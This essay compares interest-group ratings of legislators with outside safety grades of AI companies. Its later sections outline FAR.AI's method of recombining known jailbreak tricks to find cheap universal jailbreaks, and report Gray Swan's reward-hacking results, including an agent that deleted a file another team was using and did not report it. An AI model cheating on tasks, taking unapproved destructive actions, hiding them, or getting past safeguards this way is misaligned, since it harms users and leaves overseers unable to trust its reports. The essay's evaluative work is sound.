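# What interest-group ratings of legislators reveal about the pitfalls of AI lab safety indices

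## What is a legislator scorecard, and why compare it with AI safety grades?

American advocacy groups have graded members of Congress on their votes for more than a century. Outside groups now grade AI companies on their safety practices, most visibly the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. In both cases, a group with its own policy goals decides what good conduct is, picks the evidence, and reduces the result to a number or letter that readers can take in at a glance.

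The comparison is useful because political scientists have studied legislator ratings extensively. After relying on the ratings for years, they found that interest groups chose votes in a biased way and that the scores exaggerated the differences between legislators. They also had reason to worry that legislators would vote to improve their scores. AI safety grades may share some or all of these faults.

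A *scorecard* is a published rating of legislators by how often they voted the way the rating group wanted, on votes the group selected. An *AI safety index* is an outside body's published rating of AI companies on their safety practices. The *rater* is whoever designs and publishes either one.

### How a rater turns votes into a score

Interest groups build scorecards from *roll-call votes*, in which a legislature's clerk records each member's choice by name. Congress holds hundreds of these a year. A group typically hand-picks twenty to thirty of them, according to *Pick Your Poison*, a dissertation on the ratings (Kisaalita, 2020). The group then declares which side of each vote was right and reports how often each member took that side.

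An interest group can base its scorecard on a small fraction of the votes legislators cast. The *2025 Scorecard Methodology* of Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and less government spending, reports that its staff examined 1,021 floor votes from 2025. They kept 36, or about one in 28, with 19 from the House and 17 from the Senate.

Once a group has chosen the votes, calculating a score is simple. *Interest Group Scorecards and Legislative Satisfaction* (Chand, 2013) gives the example of Blanche Lincoln, then a Democratic senator from Arkansas. For its 2005 scorecard, the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, chose 20 Senate votes. Lincoln took the League's side on 13 of them, so she scored 65 percent.

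A legislator's score can depend on how missed votes are counted. In 1944 a union official in Nevada tallied the record of the state's senator Pat McCarran on votes that a national labor federation had chosen. The tally was 8 right, 8 wrong and 2 absences. McCarran scores 50 percent (8 of 16) if the absences are left out, or 44 percent (8 of 18) if they count as wrong. The official reported "a bare fifty percent" but added that the missing votes "in all probability would have been negative" (archival notes to Charnock 2018, *More Than a Score*).

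Raters still disagree about how to treat absences. Club for Growth leaves them out, but reserves the right to count one when it thinks the member's position was clear. Maine Conservation Voters, which scores state legislators, ignores excused absences but treats unexcused ones as wrong votes because it considers voting a key part of the job. Counting absences as wrong votes can make a legislator who was ill look like an opponent, while leaving them out lets a legislator avoid an awkward vote without hurting their score. Raters of AI companies face much the same problem when a company declines to answer a question.

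Scorecard makers also choose how much each vote counts. The League of Conservation Voters' *National Environmental Scorecard 2025* counted the vote to pass that year's big Republican budget bill twice in each chamber. Scorecards can include things other than votes. Heritage Action (2026), a conservative group, built its scorecard for the current Congress from twelve votes and eight bills that it wanted members to co-sponsor. Each thing that counts toward a score is called an *item*. A scorecard's items are usually votes, while an item in an AI safety index might be whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy.

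### From union records to percentages

Chand cites a claim that the American Federation of Labor made the first scorecard in 1906. The National Farmers Union also kept an early one, but its date is uncertain because the textbook to which Charnock traced it gives no original source. In the 1920s, southern chapters of the League of Women Voters compiled voting records to show sympathetic readers which politicians had agreed with them on every relevant vote.

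Legislators were receiving letter grades by 1938, an awkward precedent for grading AI companies the same way. Labor's Non-Partisan League, a union-backed political group, published a voting record that March and in July announced an "A" for candidates it supported and a "D" for those it opposed. Charnock compared the two and found that they matched only loosely. Some members with an A had voted with the League just six times out of twelve, while some with a D had done so seven times. A single vote on a bill about wages and hours mattered most, and the League also considered a member's committee post and how vulnerable the member was at the next election, none of which readers could have learned from the letters alone.

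In 1942 the Union for Democratic Action, the liberal group behind the best-known ratings, published a supplement in *The New Republic* that scored House members on 20 votes, ten of them on foreign affairs. The 1944 edition used 18 votes, only three of them on foreign affairs. From the published tallies, Charnock calculates that the average score for House Democrats from the former Confederacy fell from 76 to 53 percent. Georgia's delegation fell from 75 to 46 percent, although its members were the same. Their positions may have shifted somewhat in two years, but the more obvious change was in which votes were scored. Southern Democrats had backed the president on the war but were far less keen on his domestic program.

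The Union became Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) in 1947, and the ADA has rated Congress every year since, according to the Texas Politics Project, a University of Texas site. Its early report cards were tables of votes. During the 1950s the ADA began to publish percentages, and by 1957 it was calling them the "liberal quotient". A conservative rival, Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA), formed in 1958 and published its own index in 1960, covering 77 Senate votes since 1955 and 40 House votes since 1957.

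The ratings spread because they were percentages. A newspaper could print a percentage in a headline, and a reader could compare two senators without studying any bills. The trade magazine *Congressional Quarterly* began to print several groups' ratings side by side, and it calculated the percentage itself when a group had published only a tally of right and wrong votes. Other groups followed with their own ratings. Chand collected 105,893 ratings of individual senators, issued by 249 organizations between 1999 and 2010.

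### What the scores were for

Later scholars used ADA and ACA scores to measure polarization in Congress by tracking the growing distance between the two parties' averages over several decades. Charnock examined both groups' papers and concluded that the groups had meant the scores to help cause that polarization.

At the time, each party contained both liberals and conservatives, and some prominent political scientists thought voters would be better served by two parties that stood for clearly different things. The ADA and the ACA wanted this too. Both gave campaign help to incumbents who scored well, but the ADA favored liberal Democrats over liberal Republicans, and the ACA came to prefer conservative Republicans over conservative Democrats. In the 1964 elections the ACA assisted 200 Republicans and 17 Democrats. Soon afterwards its head, the retired admiral Ben Moreell, told the trustees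 that an analysis of the scores encouraged hope for "a realignment of the Parties on the basis of conservatism versus modern liberalism". The scores also exposed members who didn't fit, such as southern Democrats who called themselves conservatives at home. The ACA's executive director said more bluntly that the interim ratings, which the group put out between official ones, were there "to harass our opponents and compliment our boys".

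This is good evidence of the groups' intent, since it comes from letters and minutes they did not write for the public. The evidence of their effect is much weaker. Charnock says the surviving records of the groups' election results are too incomplete to show how far the groups drove the parties apart, and many other factors were also dividing the parties.

The scores were still accurate, in that a senator with a liberal quotient of 90 had voted with the ADA nine times in ten. But the groups chose the votes for a political purpose, and scholars then used the results as if a neutral party had collected them. The same caution applies to any body that grades AI companies partly to change how they behave, which is a respectable aim but a different one from measurement.

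### Who uses them

The groups that issue ratings are often the first to use them. Bloomberg Government's *Conservation Group Rates Lawmakers Amid Energy Policy Debates* describes the League of Conservation Voters' scores for 2021 as a key input to the League's decisions about which incumbents to help or oppose. Donors and rival candidates read the ratings too, and a challenger in a Republican primary can use an incumbent's low score from a conservative group against them. Legislators also pay attention to their scores. After the ACA gave August Johansen, a Republican congressman from Michigan, 97 percent in 1960, he wrote back to ask where the other 3 had gone, and took comfort in a zero from the ADA. One recipient of an award from CPAC, the conservative organization that now issues the American Conservative Union's ratings, calls the awards "highly coveted on Capitol Hill" on CPAC's website.

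Few voters will read several hundred roll calls, so a percentage from a group they trust is a sensible shortcut. The shortcut only works if voters know what the group wants, and *Heuristic Projection* (Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz, 2023) found that many don't. It asked 3,178 Americans to classify some of the country's most active interest groups as liberal, moderate or conservative. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know", and liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than to call it conservative.

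In follow-up experiments, the researchers showed people real ratings of their own representatives, but the ratings did not make people's beliefs about those representatives more accurate. A high score from a group that a person disagreed with tended to raise that person's support for the representative, when it should have lowered it. People seem to assume that an unfamiliar group shares their views. These were surveys, and Broockman and colleagues allow that the effect might fade in a real campaign, where opponents would explain what the group stands for. Still, an AI safety grade from an unfamiliar institute could easily mislead people in the same way.

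Raters print warnings about their scores, but people who quote the scores rarely include them. The Leadership Conference's *Voting Record 118th Congress* (2024), from a coalition of civil rights groups, cautions that its percentage does not show the full extent of a member's support and is neither an endorsement nor a condemnation. Club for Growth points out that floor votes leave out what a member does in committee.

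### Why scholars moved to NOMINATE

Scholars had a decent case for using the ratings. In *Dimensions of Interest Group Evaluation of the U.S. Senate, 1969-1978*, Poole (1981) analyzed every set of senator ratings he could find, 11 for 1969 and as many as 29 for a later year. A single left-right line explained about 80 percent of the variation in the ratings overall, and over 90 percent for those by the ADA and ACA. Groups with concerns as different as consumer protection and defense were mostly sorting senators along the same line.

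A legislator's *ideal point* is his or her position on that line, estimated from votes. An item's *cutpoint* is the position that separates those who pass the item from those who fail it. For example, suppose a group that favors raising the minimum wage scores a vote on it. A modest raise might win over everyone except the most conservative members, which would put the cutpoint well to the right, while a very large raise might win over only the most liberal, which would put it well to the left. If every member votes the same way, the item separates nobody, which is one reason the League of Conservation Voters leaves out nearly all votes on which members agree.

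A scorecard is like a short test for which the rater writes the questions. From the early 1980s, scholars raised a growing number of complaints about these scorecards. Kisaalita reviews their complaints that groups relied on a small set of prominent issues, built their scores differently from year to year, and made many moderates look more extreme than their full records would suggest. The political scientist James Snyder named this last effect artificial extremism. The raters themselves also tended to be at the ideological extremes.

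Poole and Howard Rosenthal meanwhile developed NOMINATE, a statistical method that estimates legislators' ideal points from nearly all roll-call votes. Roughly, it finds the arrangement of legislators and cutpoints that best fits the votes, placing members who nearly always vote together close to each other. No advocacy group picks the votes or decides which side is right. Most scholars who wanted a measure of ideology switched to NOMINATE, and interest-group ratings became a minor tool. *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2026) now updates the scores as Congress votes.

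Kisaalita gives an example of how far interest-group ratings can differ from NOMINATE scores. In its 2017 Senate ratings, the American Conservative Union gave the Democrats Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly 0 percent and Joe Manchin 8, and placed all three in the "Coalition of the Radical Left". The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, got 48, and no senator scored between her and Manchin. On NOMINATE's scale, which runs from -1 to 1, Manchin and Collins were 0.053 apart, while Manchin was 0.707 away from the most liberal Democrat. Heitkamp and Donnelly were the next most conservative Democrats after Manchin.

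The two scales have different units, so a gap on one isn't exactly comparable to a gap on the other. But the choice of votes clearly contributed to the difference. In April 2017 the Senate held four roll calls before confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Heitkamp, Donnelly and Manchin voted with the Republicans on three of them. The American Conservative Union, which said it picked votes to reflect "the ideological distinctions among our elected officials", scored only the other one, a change to the Senate's rules on which every senator voted with their party.

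## How are AI companies graded on safety?

Scorecard makers start from a public list of votes, but raters of AI companies have no such list, so they first have to decide what to look at. Some read the companies' published safety policies, some check how much the companies disclose, and some test the AI models. The best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies instead on a panel of experts, who read a long file of evidence about each company and grade the company on it.

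The institute says that competition may push companies to put profit before safety, and that it publishes comparable grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

### From 37 indicators to one grade

The institute sorts the Summer 2026 edition's 37 indicators into six domains. Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, published in December 2025. The two new ones cover military use of companies' AI and how companies respond to major safety incidents.

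The institute also had to choose which companies to grade, whereas scorecard makers score every member of a chamber. It considered which companies ranked high on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on April 11, 2026, and which were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI from the United States; Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

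The staff then gathered evidence until June 3, 2026. Most of it was public, including the technical reports that companies release with new models, research papers, policy documents, testimony and news stories. On April 20 they also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their dealings with outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions. Not answering counts against a company directly, because answering the survey is itself an indicator, and may also hurt its grade indirectly, because reviewers have less information.

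Roll-call votes are on the public record, but much of the evidence on AI companies comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices that companies keep secret, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft. It focused its indicators on areas "where meaningful differences between companies were identifiable", much as the League of Conservation Voters skips votes on which everyone agrees. Even so, some indicators do not distinguish between companies. One covers human uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. The institute found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review.

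Reviewers receive a grading sheet for each domain, with a column of facts about each company. On bug bounties, for example, the sheet shows that Anthropic pays outsiders up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on a set of five questions about biological risks. xAI's program covers ordinary security flaws but excludes its models' behavior, and the staff found no public program at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The sheets also include a summary of Chinese law, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges and the institute thinks regulation may partly explain why.

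Reviewers read everything on the sheet in a domain and give each company a single letter grade for that domain, rather than scoring each fact. They use a scale printed at the end of the sheet. For risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with strong independent review. A C means partial testing with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment at all. These standards are absolute, so in principle every company could get an A or every company could fail.

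Seven volunteers did the grading. Five are AI researchers at universities: Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute says it picked people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, but such people can still have strong views. In a comment on the institute's results page, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous". He may well be right, but a company could reasonably see some of its graders as campaigners.

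To rank the companies, the institute converts each letter grade to a number on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with steps in between for pluses and minuses. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and individual grades stay confidential.

The institute's grades are much harder to check than a senator's score, which anyone can recalculate from the list of votes. Outsiders can read all the evidence the institute's reviewers read, which is more than many raters offer, but they can't see how a reviewer got from that evidence to a C, or whether the other reviewers agreed.

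### How much does one indicator count?

Each domain makes up one sixth of the overall score, whether it contains four indicators or ten. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers can treat one as decisive and ignore another. If reviewers weighed a domain's *k* indicators evenly, each would make up 1/(6*k*) of the overall score. The table shows these nominal weights.

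| Domain | What the indicators cover | Number of indicators | Nominal weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | Four sets of safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | The company's published policy on which AI dangers trigger which precautions | 4 | 4.2% |
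| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | Legal structure, whistleblowing | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, lobbying | 10 | 1.7% |

An indicator in one of the small domains therefore counts two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing nominally makes up 12.5 percent of a company's score. The four benchmark indicators, which measure how models behave when tested, together make up 7.4 percent. These weights result from how many indicators share a domain, and nothing in the institute's method suggests that anyone intended them.

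The weights that reviewers used are unknown, and in places they were probably far from even. HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that scores models from 0 to 1 on five tests of harmful behavior, is one of the nine indicators in Current Harms. Google DeepMind's model and xAI's both scored 0.87 on it, yet Google DeepMind got a C in the domain and xAI an F. Alibaba Cloud had the highest score, 0.98, and got a C-, while Anthropic scored 0.96 and got a B-. Other evidence must have made the difference. For xAI, reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to mass-produce sexual images of children. Few readers would want a good benchmark score to cancel that out, which is the best argument for letting experts set their own weights. But this also means a company can't tell how much any single improvement would raise its grade.

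### The Summer 2026 results

No company did better than a C+, and three failed.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
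| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's full report gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage but a C in its tables, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives a C. Companies with the same letter grade can also differ. Three share a C+ for risk assessment, for instance, although the institute says OpenAI leads that domain.

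The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have helped them, or companies that take safety seriously may also be more likely to answer. The results can't distinguish these explanations. The largest gap between neighbors in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta, and the smallest is 0.01, between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A gap of 0.01 is too small to mean anything. If one reviewer raised the lower company's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.02 even if all seven reviewers graded that domain, which is enough to swap the two.

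Existential Safety was by far the weakest domain. Six companies failed it, and the best grade was a D+. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling systems more capable than people. They graded these three above the rest for doing relevant research and supporting outside researchers.

In the Safety Frameworks domain, four companies had no framework to grade, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still got a D- because they had signed general safety pledges and have dedicated safety teams. Among the companies with frameworks, reviewers mainly complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework to be the most detailed, so it still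 got the highest grade, a B- that combines both opinions.

The governance grades raise a similar problem. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta described its policy in the survey, and reviewers thought it reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that bars a former insider from criticizing it. Reviewers had almost no evidence about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. All three companies got an F, the grade reviewers would also give a company with a documented record of punishing whistleblowers.

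This fourth edition was still the newest in early December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page listed it among recent projects. The institute aims to publish twice a year, and its winter 2025 edition came out in December, so a fifth may appear soon.

### Ratings of documents and disclosure

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. It asks whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds, says what it will do when a model crosses one, and makes somebody responsible. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The advantage of rating documents is that everyone can read the same text, and a change in the text can change the score at once. TIME reported in 2025 that Anthropic's rating had fallen, partly because the company had dropped a commitment on insider threats from its framework days before releasing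 a new family of models. But a rating based on documents doesn't show whether a company follows its policy, and it leaves out useful work that the policy doesn't mention. Google DeepMind made roughly the second complaint to TIME about the 2025 ratings.

The Future of Life Institute's index uses SaferAI's four headings as the indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain. The institute also drew on evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. If the two raters rank the companies' frameworks in a similar order, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

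Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they had made particular facts public, such as where their training data came from. A second edition followed in May 2024. Of the AI ratings, this one is scored most like a legislator scorecard, since a developer's score is essentially the number of items it passes. But a developer can disclose a bad practice and still earn the point. The Future of Life Institute's Information Sharing domain also covers disclosure, but it rewards developers for policy positions too, including support for AI regulation and endorsement of a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe.

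### Another rating of company practice

AI Lab Watch is the project most similar to the institute's index. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also ran a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, that examined the companies' claims about their models' safety. Because one person made the judgments, readers know whose they are, whereas the institute averages seven people's opinions. But the project also depended on one person's time, and Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, before any of the flagship models in the institute's latest index came out. The institute has reused his list of the companies' safety research, with newer papers added, as evidence for its Existential Safety grades.

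### Ratings of tested models

Raters who test models don't need to trust what a company reports. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a ranking based on such tests on July 29, 2026. Its researchers wanted to know how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They broke known jailbreaks into their component tricks, built software that recombines these into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated the cost of finding one with their software.

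Finding an attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area they tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Unlike a letter grade, the dollar figures have a plain meaning, but they apply only to an attacker with FAR.AI's software. The researchers warn that resisting their attacks does not certify a model as secure, and that a skilled attacker would do better than their estimates assume. Their results also show how much a rating depends on what the rater examines. For risk assessment, the institute gave Google DeepMind the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the Google model in its evidence. The institute's reviewers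 were judging how thoroughly each company tests for danger, and a company can test thoroughly and still release a model with weak safeguards.

Two more ratings of tested models appeared on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduces one of them, an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm compiles the index from four public tests and one of its own. Scoring both kinds of request matters because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on a test of harmful requests alone.

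The other, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan, is broader, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Some benchmarks measure whether safeguards against chemical or biological misuse hold up, and others measure how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. The tracker's main page shows results for each benchmark but no overall grade, so readers have to decide how to weigh sycophancy against help with a chemical weapon.

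The benchmark that drew attention tested for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task or fools the system that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with freely downloadable weights did worst in the agent tests.

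Models from the same company can differ nearly as much as models from rival companies. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs on Gray Swan's test, compared with 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unlike a senator, who has one voting record, an AI company may sell several models at once, so a customer can't learn from a single company grade which of them to trust.

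## Does the choice of items decide the result?

Whoever picks the votes on a scorecard has some influence over which legislators score well. Evidence from Congress suggests that the choice of votes can badly misplace individual legislators, but that legislators often rank in much the same order whichever votes a rater picks.

### How groups pick votes

Interest groups rate legislators partly to identify friends and expose enemies, and they choose votes that help them do it. An early study of this practice, *How Interest Groups Select Issues for Rating Voting Records* (Fowler, 1982), is the source of two complaints in Kisaalita's review, about prominent issues and about inconsistency from year to year. Fowler found that scoring mostly prominent votes makes Congress look polarized.

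A prominent vote may not change policy. Of the 25 House votes the American Conservative Union scored in 2017, only four concerned measures that became part of a law, and almost half were on amendments that failed. Kisaalita thinks this makes the scorecard a poor guide to policymaking. This criticism is only partly fair, because a vote on a doomed amendment can still reveal what a member wants. But a member can also please a group by supporting something that has no chance of passing, much as a company can sign a pledge it never expects to have to keep.

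The type of vote matters too. When Kisaalita estimated legislators' positions from one type at a time, votes on procedure and on amendments came closest to the results from the full record. Votes on final passage, which newspapers are most likely to report, did worse. Votes to approve the journal, the chamber's record of its own proceedings, were useless.

Different groups' lists of votes overlap only modestly. Even so, the scores from Americans for Democratic Action and the American Conservative Union are so nearly opposite that scholars have treated one as the inverse of the other. This fits Poole's finding of a single left-right line in the ratings. If members vote along that line on almost everything, a biased sample of votes can still put most of them in roughly the right order.

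### One vote in 1938

Sometimes a single item almost entirely determines the ratings. The wages-and-hours vote that mattered most in the 1938 grades from Labor's Non-Partisan League was on a 1937 motion to send the bill back to committee, which would have stalled it. According to Charnock, every House incumbent with an A had voted against the motion, and every one with a D had voted for it.

That vote even protected John O'Connor, the New York Democrat who chaired the House Rules Committee. He was the only House member President Roosevelt tried to unseat that year, but the League did not formally oppose him because he had voted its way on the wages bill. The League was less consistent in the Senate. It opposed Millard Tydings of Maryland, who had voted for the bill, apparently because it preferred his challenger, a former coal miner with strong ties to the labor movement.

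A union-backed group had every right to care most about wages and hours, but its letter grades hid that priority.

### A teachers' union and its votes on other subjects

The National Education Association, a teachers' union, says it grades members of Congress on their support for public education and educators. Kisaalita checked the votes the union scored from 2007 to 2014 against a research database that classifies each vote by subject. Only 14 of the 70 House votes and 5 of the 52 Senate votes were about education. Another 11 House votes were about labor, and 11 were about the economy.

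The NEA's House scorecard for 2013 and 2014 included votes on immigration and on background checks for gun buyers, and nine of its 22 votes concerned the budget. One of the other votes was on an amendment to a spending bill for military construction and veterans. The amendment would have blocked money for enforcing the Davis-Bacon Act, which sets minimum pay on federal building projects, and the union wanted representatives to vote no.

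The NEA said it scored labor votes because unions and collective bargaining were under attack. That is a sensible concern for a union, and a teacher who belongs to it may want to know how legislators voted. But the score could mislead a parent who uses it to judge which legislators support schools, since a legislator who favors school spending but dislikes the Davis-Bacon Act would lose points.

Kisaalita then tested whether the off-subject votes changed the result. She estimated each member's position from the votes the NEA scored, from all votes, and from education votes alone, and calculated the correlations between the estimates, where 1 means perfect agreement.

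| Estimates compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| NEA's chosen votes and all votes | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Education votes and all votes | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| NEA's chosen votes and education votes | 0.88 to 0.95 |

All of these are high. Members who supported the NEA on guns and budgets were mostly the ones who supported it on schools. But the loosest match is between the NEA's scorecard and education votes, the one readers of an education scorecard would care about most. The scorecard was a slightly better guide to whether a member was liberal or conservative than to how the member voted on education.

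The published scores may also be less reliable than the table suggests. Kisaalita used a statistical model that allows some votes to be more informative than others, while a scorecard just counts them. The political scientist Sarah Anderson had earlier used simple agreement scores and found weaker correlations between the NEA's scores and NOMINATE, ranging from the mid-0.70s to the low 0.80s.

### John Kerry's missing votes

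In February 2004, *National Journal*, a nonpartisan magazine, ranked John Kerry as the most liberal senator of 2003. Government Executive's *Kerry rated most liberal member of Senate* (2004) reported the ranking while Kerry was the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination. *National Journal*'s reporters and editors had chosen 62 votes on economic, social and foreign policy, and a computer ranked senators by how they voted.

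The *New York Post*'s headline was "Survey: Kerry A Flaming Liberal". At a debate that month, Kerry called the ranking "laughable" and complained that he had voted on only 37 of the 62 items and missed the other 25. He had actually voted on 25 and missed 37, so his mistake made his case look weaker than it was.

In *"The Most Liberal Senator"?*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) reanalyzed the same 62 votes. Their model assumes that a senator tends to vote for whichever of two positions is nearer to the senator's own, called the ideal point, which it estimates with a margin of error. The margin grows when a senator misses votes. It also grows when a senator always votes the same way, just as a perfect test score doesn't show how much a student knows.

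Kerry's record had both problems. On the 25 items he voted on, he was indistinguishable from two other Democrats, Paul Sarbanes and Jack Reed. Clinton and colleagues put the chance that Kerry was the most liberal senator at 38 percent in their main analysis and 30 percent in their conclusion, and they could not rule out that he was only the 20th most liberal. They also analyzed all 498 votes in the previous Congress on which senators had disagreed, of which Kerry had missed only 15. Their best estimate for that Congress was that he ranked 16th, and the chance that he ranked first was close to zero.

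That second analysis covers different years, so it doesn't prove the 2003 ranking was wrong. But in *National Journal*'s own ratings over his whole career, Kerry was the 11th most liberal senator, which also suggests 2003 was unusual.

Brookings' *Presidential Candidates* likewise called the rating misleading because of the missed votes, and noted that George W. Bush's campaign had used it effectively. When Clinton and colleagues added Bush himself to the analysis, based on his announced positions, he came out at least as conservative as any Republican senator.

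The missing votes were probably not random either. A senator running for president comes back to Washington when the party needs every vote, and those occasions tend to be the most partisan. In May 2003, Kerry rearranged the launch of his health care plan to vote against Bush's tax cut. The majority party can also schedule difficult votes for days when its opponents' candidates are campaigning.

No advocacy group chose these 62 votes, but the ranking was still wrong because Kerry was scored on fewer and more partisan votes than most of his colleagues. AI companies may differ even more in which items they are scored on, because each company decides what to disclose and therefore which indicators have any evidence.

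### AI indicators that stray from the subject

The scorecard cases involve three faults that are easy to confuse. An item may have little to do with the scorecard's stated subject, it may test whether those being rated agree with the rater's program, or it may count something that another item already counts. Each of these criticisms could also apply to some indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

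Straying from the subject is the hardest fault to establish, because the index covers how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI, and few topics clearly fall outside that. User privacy, for example, is part of responsible conduct but has less to do with catastrophic risk, and the Future of Life Institute describes its own goal as reducing large-scale risks. A reader who wants to know which company is least likely to cause a disaster should not have to consider how each one handles privacy.

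The indicator on military use, new in 2026, is more contentious. It covers how far a company supplies armed forces with AI, and the policies and safeguards that govern the work. The institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result, yet reviewers still criticized the company for "questionable military engagements". They may be right, but someone who thinks democracies need the best AI for their defense would count some of the same work in a company's favor. The indicator is also an odd fit for the Current Harms domain, which is supposed to cover demonstrated outcomes "rather than commitments or processes".

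The other new indicator, on major safety incidents, is much easier to defend, because harm is a large part of what most people mean by safety. It records harm that a company's products caused or allegedly caused, and how the company responded. But the raw count can mislead, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more reported incidents than an equally safe one that few people use.

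### AI indicators that reward agreement with the rater

The Union for Democratic Action's 1942 scorecard was titled "A Congress to Win the War", but half of the 20 House votes it counted were on domestic policy. Critics saw it as a test of loyalty to Roosevelt's New Deal presented as a test of patriotism. The editor of *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, complained that the list made "Tories Look Like Liberals and Vice Versa".

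The treatment of two congressmen gave the critics a good argument. Charnock writes that Vito Marcantonio, a left-wing member from New York, was left off the group's list of "obstructionists" even though he had opposed the president's foreign policy during the pact between Hitler and Stalin. James Van Zandt, a Pennsylvania Republican, was listed for his earlier involvement with a group that had wanted to keep America out of the war. But Van Zandt was a naval reservist who served in both the Atlantic and the Pacific during that session of Congress, and the real reason for listing him seems to have been his conservatism on domestic issues.

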